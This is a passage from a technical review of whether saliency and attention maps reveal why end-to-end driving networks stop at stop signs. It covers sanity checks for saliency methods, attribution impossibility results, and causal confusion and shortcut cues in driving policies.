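All three of those tests measured steering. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, also looked at planned speed, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. Their planner, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of surrounding objects instead of camera images, so they could delete an object without leaving a black patch. They deleted each object in turn and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the planned path moved by more than 1.5 metres on average. The thresholds are this high because the planner is noisy. Listing the same objects in a different order can change its plan.

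They then checked whether the planner's attention weights identified the same objects. They tried three ways of combining the weights across the network, and none identified every relevant object. A loose cut-off included many objects that made no difference, while a strict one excluded some that did. The weights in the last layer, which researchers often use, performed worst. Attention worked well on straight roads with a single lane in each direction, but less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections, where a car is likely to meet a stop sign.

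Earlier work on PlanT had been more favourable to attention. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez explain that PlanT's developers let a rule-based driver react only to the object that received the most attention, and checked whether the driver avoided collisions. This test shows whether the object matters for safe driving, but not whether it changed PlanT's own plan, which is what we need to know to explain a particular stop.

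The newer result has limits too. The objects were road users moved by a traffic simulator, so it applies to signs only by analogy. Deleting one object at a time also misses redundant causes, such as two cars queuing at a junction. Some of the objects that attention seems to highlight wrongly could be redundant causes, which may be more common at intersections. The threshold of 2.0 metres per second is about 4.5 miles per hour, so the test could also miss an object that made the difference between a full stop and a slow roll.

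Attention can also be high on parts of the image that hardly affect the driving. The maps from a driving model in *Discrete-WAM* (2026) are bright on the sky. Masking the upper part of the image made the planned path only slightly worse, whereas keeping only the upper part gave the worst results of all. The researchers interpret the sky as partly an "attention sink", a place where the network puts weight that it doesn't need elsewhere. When they masked it, attention moved to lane markings, vehicles and traffic signs. A sign can therefore get brighter on such a map even though the sign itself hasn't changed.

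Do and colleagues report braking, but without the masking test. In one scene, a vehicle turned across the car's path and the original network barely braked (at most 0.035 on a scale where 1 is full braking). After retraining, braking reached 0.626 in the same frames, and the heatmap was more concentrated on the vehicle. We'd expect this if the network had started to brake because of the vehicle. But retraining changed the whole network, so it could have changed the heatmap and the braking separately.

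The most direct evidence about braking comes from Gagvani and colleagues' work on a planner's internal features. To find the features that respond to stop signs, they added signs to camera images while keeping the car's route and past motion fixed. In a separate experiment, braking rose or fell steadily as they turned a feature up or down. Together these results would connect the sign to the brakes if the same feature appears in both experiments and a real sign changes it enough to affect braking.

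They also measured how much of the variation in the planner's internal activity depends on the image. They combined 9,000 images with three routes and two histories of the car's motion. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the route or past motion. The other two-thirds or so came from the route and past motion alone. These shares depend on which routes and histories they chose, but even an accurate heatmap over the image can't show the influence of the route and past motion alone.

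### Maps that highlight stop signs

Waymo's *Attentional Bottleneck* is much closer to the engineer's question, because its maps highlight stop signs while the car is slowing down. It modifies ChauffeurNet, a planner that works from top-down drawings of the scene. Separate drawings show the road map (including lanes, crosswalks and stop signs), speed limits, traffic lights, other road users, the intended route and the car's recent positions.

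Ordinary attention produces vague maps, so Waymo's researchers compressed the attended information into a single short list of numbers, the "bottleneck", which forces the network to be selective. The resulting maps are sparse. When the car slows, they highlight stop signs, yield signs, crosswalks or cars ahead, and one sequence shows the car stopping at an intersection with four-way stop signs. The researchers call this "plausible visual evidence" of what triggered the behaviour.

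The researchers support the claim by changing the scene. In one example, the map was bright on the vehicles ahead, and when the researchers deleted those vehicles, it became bright on a stop sign. In another, they changed a red light to green, and the bright region moved from the light to the vehicles ahead. They conclude that the model focuses on the correct cues. However, they compare only the maps and don't report whether the car would still have stopped. The examples therefore show that the map responds sensibly to the scene, but not what the braking depends on. The first example also suggests caution in interpreting a dark sign, because the stop sign was there from the start but became bright only after the vehicles were deleted.

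The researchers also show attention maps that miss the apparent cause. At some intersections, the map was dark on the oncoming lanes, although a driver should look both ways before turning right. The researchers suggest that either the driving model ignored the lanes or the map failed to explain what the model did. The map looks the same in both cases, but only the first would make the car dangerous.

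A more basic problem is that the planner receives some inputs directly, through a separate branch without attention, because passing all the inputs through the bottleneck either cluttered the maps or made the driving worse. The researchers describe these direct inputs as dense context, such as lane geometry and how the lanes connect, and compare them to a driver's knowledge of the overall map. In ChauffeurNet, the road map image contains both the lanes and the stop signs. If the planner receives that whole image directly, as the description suggests, a stop sign can affect the braking through either branch, but the heatmap shows only the branch with attention.

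A sign could then be dark on the map and still cause the stop through the direct branch, or be bright when the direct branch alone would have been enough. *Attentional Bottleneck* itself makes this criticism of an earlier attention model, warning that giving the model the whole scene as an extra input "may compromise the causality of the attention". Erasing the sign from one branch at a time would show how much each contributes to the stop. ChauffeurNet's developers erased stop signs in their original study, but the network had no attention branch then.

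### Better maps, better driving?

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use driving performance as evidence. They changed the training of an existing network so that its internal feature maps would respond to different parts of the image. In simulation, its driving score rose from 53 to 62 out of 100, and it ran red lights a quarter as often. They link these improvements to its saliency maps, which covered more of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights in view.

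In one simulated town, the new network's maps covered 30% of the area of these objects, compared with 9% for the baseline. But for both networks, only about 2% of the highlighted area was on these objects. These averages suggest that the new network's maps highlighted roughly three times as much of the picture, which can increase coverage by itself. The maps come from EigenCam, which displays the dominant pattern of activity in a layer of the network. EigenCam doesn't use the steering or braking output, so the overlap scores can't show what the network's steering or braking depends on.

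Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared saliency with steering directly. The network computes steering in two ways, from predicted controls and from a predicted path, and they correlated each with the amount of saliency. The figures in brackets are the squared correlations, which give the share of the variation in steering that goes along with saliency.

| Steering from | New network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
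| Predicted controls | +0.122 (1.5%) | −0.223 (5.0%) |
| Predicted path | +0.186 (3.5%) | −0.060 (0.4%) |

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn take the change from a negative to a positive correlation as a sign that the new network attends to cues that matter for driving. But steering runs from −1 to 1, with left and right at opposite ends. If saliency is a total amount, a positive correlation means only that there is more of it when the car steers towards one side. Swapping the labels for left and right would reverse every sign in the table. The strength of the correlation is more informative than its sign, and it is weak throughout. For steering from predicted controls, the correlation is about three times stronger in the baseline, although they attribute the threefold advantage to the new network.

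The new network drove better than the baseline except at stop signs. On the test routes, it committed 0.14 stop-sign violations per kilometre, against 0.09 for the baseline. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn point out that most stop signs on these routes are painted on the road. The paint comes into view only briefly, so a slow car has a better chance of stopping in time. The baseline was slower, hesitated more and got stuck about six times as often, so they regard its better stop-sign record as incidental. If they are right, the baseline passed some of its stop-sign tests because it was slow, not because it saw the signs better.

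They expect the new network to do better with upright signs, which are visible from further away. But on a public leaderboard with different routes, the two networks tied at 0.17 violations per kilometre, although the new one drove faster. The other five leading systems all had 0.00, and four of them had extra training for traffic rules. The overlap scores exclude stop signs, so they don't show whether the new network's maps were bright or dark on the signs it failed to obey.

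## Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

Suppose the weights in a driving network (the numbers that training adjusts) are all random, so the network has learned nothing about stop signs. If its saliency map still highlights the sign, the highlighting must come from the image, the network's architecture or the method that made the map. The same highlighting on the trained network's map would then be poor evidence that the network had learned to respond to signs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and researchers still run them on new methods.

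### Random weights and random labels

One test destroys what the network has learned, a layer at a time:

1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map of the same image again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every layer is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

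Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, an image classifier and one of the networks they tested, in 17 stages. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others trained, and got much the same results.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, leaving no useful relationship between image and label to learn. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, it did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

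They measured similarity in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps match in the order of importance they give the pixels. One uses the signed scores, and the other uses absolute values, which treat evidence for and against the output alike. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares patterns of brightness and contrast patch by patch. The fourth, called HOG, correlates summaries of the edge directions in each part of the two maps. Identical maps score 1 on all four, and unrelated random maps score about 0.

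| Method | What happened as the weights became random | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | The map stayed almost the same | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map stayed almost the same | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signed ranks fell to about 0 at once, but the picture looked similar | Split |

Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives a crisper picture. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM map. In a network that estimates children's ages from hand X-rays, the Guided Backprop map was almost the same with trained weights as with random ones.

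Whether a method passes depends partly on how the maps are compared. Measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. With integrated gradients, the signed ranks no longer matched at all after several stages of randomisation, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so an engineer judging by eye would have missed the change.

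### How an untrained network can highlight a stop sign

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a procedure that marks abrupt changes in an image without using a trained model. Some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop, looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

They explain the resemblance with a very small network. It slides one 3-by-3 filter of random weights over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The slope of the output at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights for nearby positions with a positive response. In an even patch of sky, the nearby responses are all positive or all zero, so every pixel gets the same slope. Along an edge, some are positive and others are zero, so the slope differs and the edge shows up on the map even though the filter's weights are random.

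A stop sign has a sharp octagonal border and large letters, so this effect would make it stand out at most junctions. Methods that multiply the slope by the pixel's value also tend to give brighter pixels larger scores. For example, if a network only computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with random weights, then integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel a score equal to its brightness times its weight. On average, the scores of white letters with a brightness of 0.9 are nine times as large as those of a dark hedge with a brightness of 0.1.

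The engineer can check for both effects by running the same method on an untrained copy of the driving network. If the sign is just as bright on the untrained copy's map, its brightness on the original map is not evidence of what the network learned.

VisualBackProp would fail the early stages of the weight test because it does not use PilotNet's last three layers. Randomising those layers would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged.

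The label test is harder to apply to driving. The engineer could shuffle the drivers' braking records among the video frames and train a network to memorise them. But that network might use the sign to recognise a particular frame, so a bright sign on its map could be correct.

### The dispute over the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine whether a saliency method passes the check. One of the original test sets contains handwritten digits on an empty background. A trained network should respond to the digit, and one with random weights will too, because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps from the two networks therefore don't prove that the method ignores the weights.

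They built tasks in which a trained network has to treat parts of the image differently. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, and only one of them determined the label. For example, a picture of an espresso next to a baboon might be labeled "espresso". Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in a network with random weights, so Guided Backprop passed the test.

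The evidence consists of example maps, but the argument is sound. As Chaszczewicz (2023) explains in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a failed check does not show that a method is insensitive to weights in general. The engineer still needs a map that depends on the weights in this network at this junction. A scene with several sharp-edged objects, such as a billboard and a parked van as well as the sign, would be a better test than a lone sign against the sky.

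*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticises both the measurement and the randomisation. SSIM falls towards zero when two maps are unrelated, so a method that produced new random speckle for every network would get an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks are rather speckled, which may partly explain their success.

Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. If these layers respond strongly to the sign and weakly to a hedge, the layers above usually preserve that difference, even with random weights. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of equal size and contributes positively to the next neuron. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the less active group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. The half-random network's output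 still depends more on the sign than on the hedge, so a good map of it should still be bright on the sign.

Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. The regions chosen by Guided Backprop mattered more to the trained network's output than those chosen by the gradient or integrated gradients. Guided Backprop had failed the weight test, but it did better on this one, which is much closer to the engineer's question. Binder and colleagues concede that blurred patches make unnatural images. They advise using the weight test only to find out whether randomisation affects a map, and never to rank the methods that pass.

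Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two fixes. One reduces the influence of noise by sampling. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing two maps. They report that both versions are more reliable, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the same two. With either fix, the images and the task still affect the result.

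Papers from 2026 still differ on how to measure the change in a map after randomisation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism but keeps rank correlations of absolute scores, which Binder and colleagues had also criticised. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), different measures gave conflicting results for one method's maps of medical images. The maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance.

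A map's appearance is no better guide to whether it depends on what the network has learned. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps resemble the output of an edge detector, but after the network was fully randomised, the old and new highlighted regions in 100 photographs had an overlap score of only 0.042, where 1 means identical. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps of a new method called SplitLRP hardly changed when the researchers randomised the last three layers of a classifier (about 0.99 by HOG and 1.00 by rank). Binder and colleagues' argument applies here, since the lower layers were still trained.

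The weight test changes the network and keeps the image the same. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) instead keep a steering network fixed and compare its maps of a real street scene and a synthetic copy. To make a map, they search for a small change to the image that shifts the predicted steering by a set amount, and mark the pixels that had to change. In scenes they had not used to train their image generators, the agreement between the two steering outputs was almost unrelated to the distance between the two maps (a rank correlation of −0.072). The same network can therefore steer similarly in two matching scenes even when its maps highlight different places. It may have used different evidence in each scene, but the method is also noisy, as Safaei and colleagues acknowledge.

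### What a pass establishes

Passing the two tests shows that the map depends on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. For example, a network could report the signs around the car, as Tesla's does, but brake only in response to the painted word STOP. Training would give it filters that respond to stop signs, so a map of filter activity would be bright on the sign. Randomising all the weights would destroy those filters and change the map. The method would therefore pass, even though the sign has no influence on the braking.

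Something similar happens in real networks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on a cue that had nothing to do with the task: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed the reliance by adding the cue to images that lacked it. A network counted as dependent if this switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue. They then measured by SSIM how closely each map matched an ideal map that marked only the cue. These are the results for the tag in a classifier of dog breeds:

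| Network | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps matched the ideal almost equally well in both networks, and the gradient matched it slightly better in the network that ignored the tag. The gap was wider on X-rays (0.67 against 0.46 for integrated gradients). All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, which has no outline to highlight.

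The exact figures are somewhat suspect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of measure to artificial heatmaps in a toy task. A perfect heatmap scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965, so a high SSIM may mean very little.

Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with 200 people is stronger evidence. About half had trained a model before. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and only some were warned which irrelevant cues to look for. Without that warning, people who saw smoothed-gradient heatmaps gave the flawed classifier a median of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only its predictions. The maps seem to have made them a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject it. With the warning, people who saw the heatmaps still gave the flawed classifier a 3 and gave the sound one a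 4. The only group that rejected the flawed classifier, with a median of 2, had the warning and used a different tool, which measures how much an output depends on concepts that the user names in advance.

An engineer who sees a stop sign highlighted on the map is in a similar position. Everyone already has the sign in mind as the cue, and nothing on the map gives the engineer a reason to look for a cue that has no clear outline.

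Cardozo and colleagues reply that the maps do contain the missing information, in a form that people can't see. They trained 100 small networks that relied on an irrelevant cue and 100 that didn't, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from a single heatmap. On networks it had not seen before, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was added noise, where guessing would give 50%. It often succeeded even on images without the cue. However, somebody has to know the cue to train the 100 dependent networks. An engineer could build such a detector for braking that relies on painted words, but would first have to suspect that the words were affecting the braking.

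### What a score can't reveal, however good the method

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for one large family of methods, the score of a feature need not reveal anything about how the network would respond if that feature changed. The theorem has these conditions:

- The method is *complete*: its scores add up to the output's difference from the (average) baseline output.
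- It is *linear*: if the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP (a widely used version of Shapley values) meet both conditions.
- The feature varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to contain one that behaves in any given way within that range and follows simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally qualify.

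Suppose that the engineer adopts a rule for reading the sign's score, and the rule delivers the verdict "depends on the sign" or "doesn't". Its sensitivity is the lowest chance of a correct verdict among all networks that do depend on the sign in some specified way. Its specificity is the same for networks that don't. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule that looks only at the score can guarantee anything better.

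The proof changes the network's behavior on inputs the engineer isn't examining. In a simplified case, a single brightness value describes the patch of image where the sign stands: 0 for the black baseline, 0.5 for the hedge that would be visible if the sign were gone, and 0.7 for the sign. Everything else stays fixed, and the output is 1 if the car stops. By completeness, the sign's score is the output at 0.7 minus the output at 0.

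| Black (0) | Hedge (0.5) | Sign (0.7) | Sign's score | Would the car still stop without the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | drives on | stops | 1 | no |
| drives on | stops | stops | 1 | yes |
| stops | drives on | stops | 0 | no |
| stops | stops | stops | 0 | yes |

Neither score settles the question, because each only compares the sign with a black patch. The engineer wants to know what would happen if the hedge were there instead of the sign. Using the hedge as the baseline would answer that, but the score would then be no more than a hiding test.

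Integrated gradients depend on the network's weights, as the fall in their signed ranks showed. But the theorem still applies to them, so passing the weight test isn't enough for a map to answer the engineer's question.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the methods might work better on networks trained on real data. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict from the scores how the output would respond to moderate changes in single features. On the three image datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. So did the plain gradient and two other local methods, although these sometimes did much better on tables of numbers. The features in the image tests were single pixels, so the results could be different for something as large as a stop sign, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

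The theorem doesn't cover every kind of map. Grad-CAM and attention weights don't satisfy its conditions, so it doesn't show whether they are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, which don't include removing a sign.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, for features that tend to occur together, such as a stop sign and the painted word. When equally good models rank two such features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features. In the invented example of 1,000 approaches, a policy that depended only on the sign and one that depended only on the paint imitated the driver almost equally well. If retraining a network from a new random start can turn the first into the second, the bright patch on a faithful map has to move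 from the sign to the paint. A map made before the latest software update may therefore show a dependence that no longer exists.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to run the network many times on changed inputs. Provided that there is a limit L on how steeply the output can change, they show that n runs at random values of one feature detect a dependence with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

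where δ is the range of the changes and ε the smallest effect worth detecting. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give about 92%. The cost rises steeply with the number of features, and for ten pixels they estimate roughly 20,000 runs. That is the price of searching for any effect that those pixels might have. The engineer has a much narrower question, about one sign and one scene without it, and for a given replacement image it takes a single extra run to see whether the network still brakes.

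## Which other cues could make a network stop at a stop sign?

If the car still brakes after an engineer removes the stop sign from its input, something else must be enough to make it stop. Junctions contain many other possible cues. *DriveFoundry* (2026) includes a sample scene with a stop sign, the word STOP on the road, a T-junction and a vehicle on the cross street. According to the written annotation, the sign requires a stop regardless of cross traffic. Recordings of drivers lack such explanations, so a network may learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason the action is right.

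| Cue | How it can reach the network | Could a heatmap of the camera image show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Painted word and stop line | Camera | Yes, as a patch separate from the sign |
| Shape of the junction | Camera or map | Only vaguely, because the evidence is spread over kerbs, lane lines and gaps between buildings |
| Crossing traffic | Camera | Yes, although its speed only shows over several frames |
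| Braking car ahead | Camera | Yes, but the patch may not show whether its brake lights or the shrinking gap mattered |
| The car's own falling speed | Speed reading, or several video frames | Not if it is a reading; from video, only as scattered patches of background |
| A known location | GPS, map or stored memory | No, unless the network recognises the place by a visible landmark |

Tesla's network receives motion data and maps as well as video, so the last two rows apply to a real driving system. If a speed reading causes the stop, the sign may still be the brightest patch on a rescaled heatmap.

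Even without a speed reading, a network can get information about the car's motion from camera images. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes a network that receives several frames at once. As the car moves, background objects shift between frames, revealing how the car has been moving. A network that used these shifts to decide when to brake might produce a heatmap with bright specks on hedges and walls, which an engineer could easily dismiss as noise.

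### Braking because the car is already braking

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imagined networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives a view of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same view with the dashboard covered. Network A learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings very well, but on the road the light comes on only once the car is braking, so Network A fails to brake for a pedestrian. Network B has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives well.

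This is causal confusion, the error in which an imitating policy relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but did not cause it. It explains how extra information can make driving worse. Testing network A on fresh recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking still occur together there. When the network drives, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer reliably indicates when an expert would brake. De Haan and colleagues describe this as a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives.

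A policy can score well on recorded driving by repeating the driver's previous action. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once, for five seconds. This policy is wrong on two of the 600 frames, the one where braking starts and the one where it ends, so it is right 99.7% of the time. When the same policy drives the car, its previous action is always "don't brake", so it never stops.

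A year earlier, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) had described this problem for stop signs in *ChauffeurNet*, their paper on the Waymo planner of the same name. In their example, a network learns to stop for a sign only if the car's recent positions show that it is already slowing down. The network would then never stop at a sign in a closed-loop test, where its actions change what it observes next. To force the network to find other cues, they deleted the past positions from half of the training examples. They present the missed stop sign as a possibility, not a measured result. One of ChauffeurNet's input drawings shows the past positions, so a heatmap of that drawing could in principle reveal the problem.

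De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on simple control tasks and video games. In the games, they printed a symbol for the player's previous action on the screen and trained otherwise identical networks with and without it. In Pong, the network with the symbol was better at predicting the expert's moves on recordings it hadn't trained on, but it scored lower when it played. Nothing else differed between the networks, so this is good evidence that the extra information caused the lower score.

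Wang and colleagues compared two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions to correct the driving | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

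The policy with history imitated the recordings better, but it drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. The results fit that explanation, but the collision figures vary widely, and the comparison doesn't show which cue either policy used.

They suggest finding the right cues by experiment. In the dashboard example, someone could switch the brake light on and off and would see no change in the expert's braking. When there are many possible cues, they train one network that can work with any subset of them. They then look for the best subset, either by letting the network drive with different subsets or by asking an expert about situations where the network's action depends on which subset it uses. The six cues in the table above would give 2⁶ = 64 subsets.

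### What newer work adds

Later driving networks depended heavily on "ego status", meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and turning. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a planner called VAD by altering one input at a time. The test was open-loop, meaning that the planner's actions didn't affect what it observed next, so the researchers could compare its planned path with the one the human driver took.

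| Change to the input | Average error of the planned path |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m |

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths were only slightly worse. The large errors in the last two rows are less surprising, since any planner given half the true speed should plan a shorter path. But a speed reading of zero made VAD plan to stay almost still while the images showed the road as usual, so no heatmap of those images could explain the planned stop.

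These figures are averages over all the test scenes, and in 73.9% of the data the car is driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed usually works. They show that a speed reading can largely replace the cameras on such a test, but they don't show what VAD relies on at a stop sign.

Some designers respond by restricting the speed reading. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) adds a separate branch that plans from the scene without the speed reading. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) left the car's speed out of PlanT 2.0 because including it made the driving worse, which they attribute to causal confusion. But PlanT 2.0 still receives the speed limit. When the researchers raised the limit in a scene with a pedestrian crossing, the planner moved its stopping point closer to the pedestrian. They think it had learned to treat a high limit as a sign that the car was going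 fast and needed a longer braking distance. Removing the car's speed had apparently led the network to estimate it from the speed limit.

Research on robots suggests that giving a policy a long history doesn't always make it copy past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) studied diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Their actions depended less on past actions than the expert's did, the opposite of what causal confusion predicts. *BPP* (2026) found that policies relied less on misleading history when trained to predict 50 future actions at a time instead of 10. This helped even when the robot carried out only 10 before planning again, presumably because repeating the last action is a poor way to predict a long sequence. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*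 (2026) reports that more training data also substantially reduces the problem.

Causal confusion is still a problem, though. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), it is why the vast majority of imitation policies still use no history, or only one or two frames. Tesla's network, which uses 30 seconds of video, has many more chances to make this mistake, though presumably also much more data to correct it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge in end-to-end driving. It adds that when a driving model also uses language, better scores may come from new shortcuts in the language.

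### Stopping for traffic instead of the sign

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports the clearest finding about stop signs themselves. Stop-sign violations were common when the researchers tested their driving policies in the CARLA simulator. They had trained the policies by self-play in a different simulator, using a simulated version of Tartu, Estonia. Many copies of a policy drove around one another and learned from rewards and penalties, without human recordings. The input was a list of nearby objects and map lines, not camera images.

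Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations and found that the policy stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching the junction.

| Share of violations | What happened |
|---|---|
| 62% | There was no other vehicle that the car needed to yield to |
| 24% | The car stopped to yield, but before or after the stop sign |
| 14% | The car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation |

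In busy traffic, this policy would often appear to obey stop signs. Removing the crossing vehicle would expose it immediately.

The likely cause is the training setup. The map of Tartu used the same kind of line for yield signs and stop signs. Yield signs are much more common in the city, so the setup treated every such line as a yield line and didn't penalise cars for crossing it. Cars were penalised for collisions and received a small reward whenever they moved at 2.5 metres per second or more. The policy therefore benefited from stopping for a crossing car, but stopping at an empty junction could only reduce its reward.

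Sisask and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Gigaflow, the system they set out to reproduce, committed almost no stop-sign violations on the same benchmarks, but they couldn't establish how it was rewarded at stop lines because its developers' descriptions conflict. Their next experiment supports the hypothesis. They built 63 scenes in which two cars would collide unless one gave way, with a stop line in front of the car on the side road. The car on the main road had priority but gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. The experiment tested which car gives way rather than whether a car halts at a stop sign, but the results provide no evidence that the policy used the stop lines at all.

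The policy stops for the wrong reason, but this isn't causal confusion. As Schulte and Poupart (2024) explain in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, a network that learns from someone else's driving may not have access to everything that influenced the driver. In an example they discuss, the driver reacts to the tail light of the car ahead, but the learner receives only the positions and speeds of other cars. A policy that learns from its own trials doesn't have this problem, because its actions depend only on its own inputs. The Tartu policy correctly learned what its training rewarded, so the training would have to reward stopping, and hiding cues from the policy wouldn't help.

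Reasons hidden from the cameras affect what a network learns by imitation. If a parked van hides the stop sign, a driver who knows the junction will still stop, and the recording will teach the network to stop for whatever else is in view. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, studied a similar mismatch in simulation, where the usual rule-based expert brakes for road users that the network's cameras can't see. They restricted the expert mostly to what the cameras could show and made it more cautious. Training a network on the new demonstrations raised its score from 23 to about 34 out of 100 on one benchmark and from 83.6 to 84.9 on another. Some of the gain may come from the added caution, and the scores cover driving in general, not stop signs.

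### Reacting to the objects around a sign

When objects always appear together in training, a network can also respond to one in place of another. Gerstenecker and colleagues show this with a traffic warning sign that stands in front of a row of cones in CARLA's construction scenes. PlanT 2.0 normally steers around them. When the researchers removed the cones and left the sign in place, the planner didn't react to it. When they moved the whole construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. They blame the lack of variety in the simulator, where one arrangement of objects is enough to trigger a memorised response.

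Cones are related to the warning much as paint is related to the sign in the invented example of 1,000 approaches. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) reports a similar result for crosswalks, where a planner without the sign's identity still obeyed the rule every time because the markings and pedestrians remained.

PlanT 2.0 also used the direction its own car was facing. The expert driver in its training data pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the road is clear, so a turned car in that data means it is safe to go. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car by hand in four scenes with oncoming traffic. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, even though the other cars were still coming. At a junction, a policy could similarly learn that it is safe to go once the car has crept past the stop line.

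In another scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner's car. PlanT 2.0 began to slow before the parked car had moved. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that the arrangement of parked cars is unique and easy to recognise. When they placed the planner's car less than six metres from the parked car, the planner accelerated to 36 km/h, which would have caused a crash.

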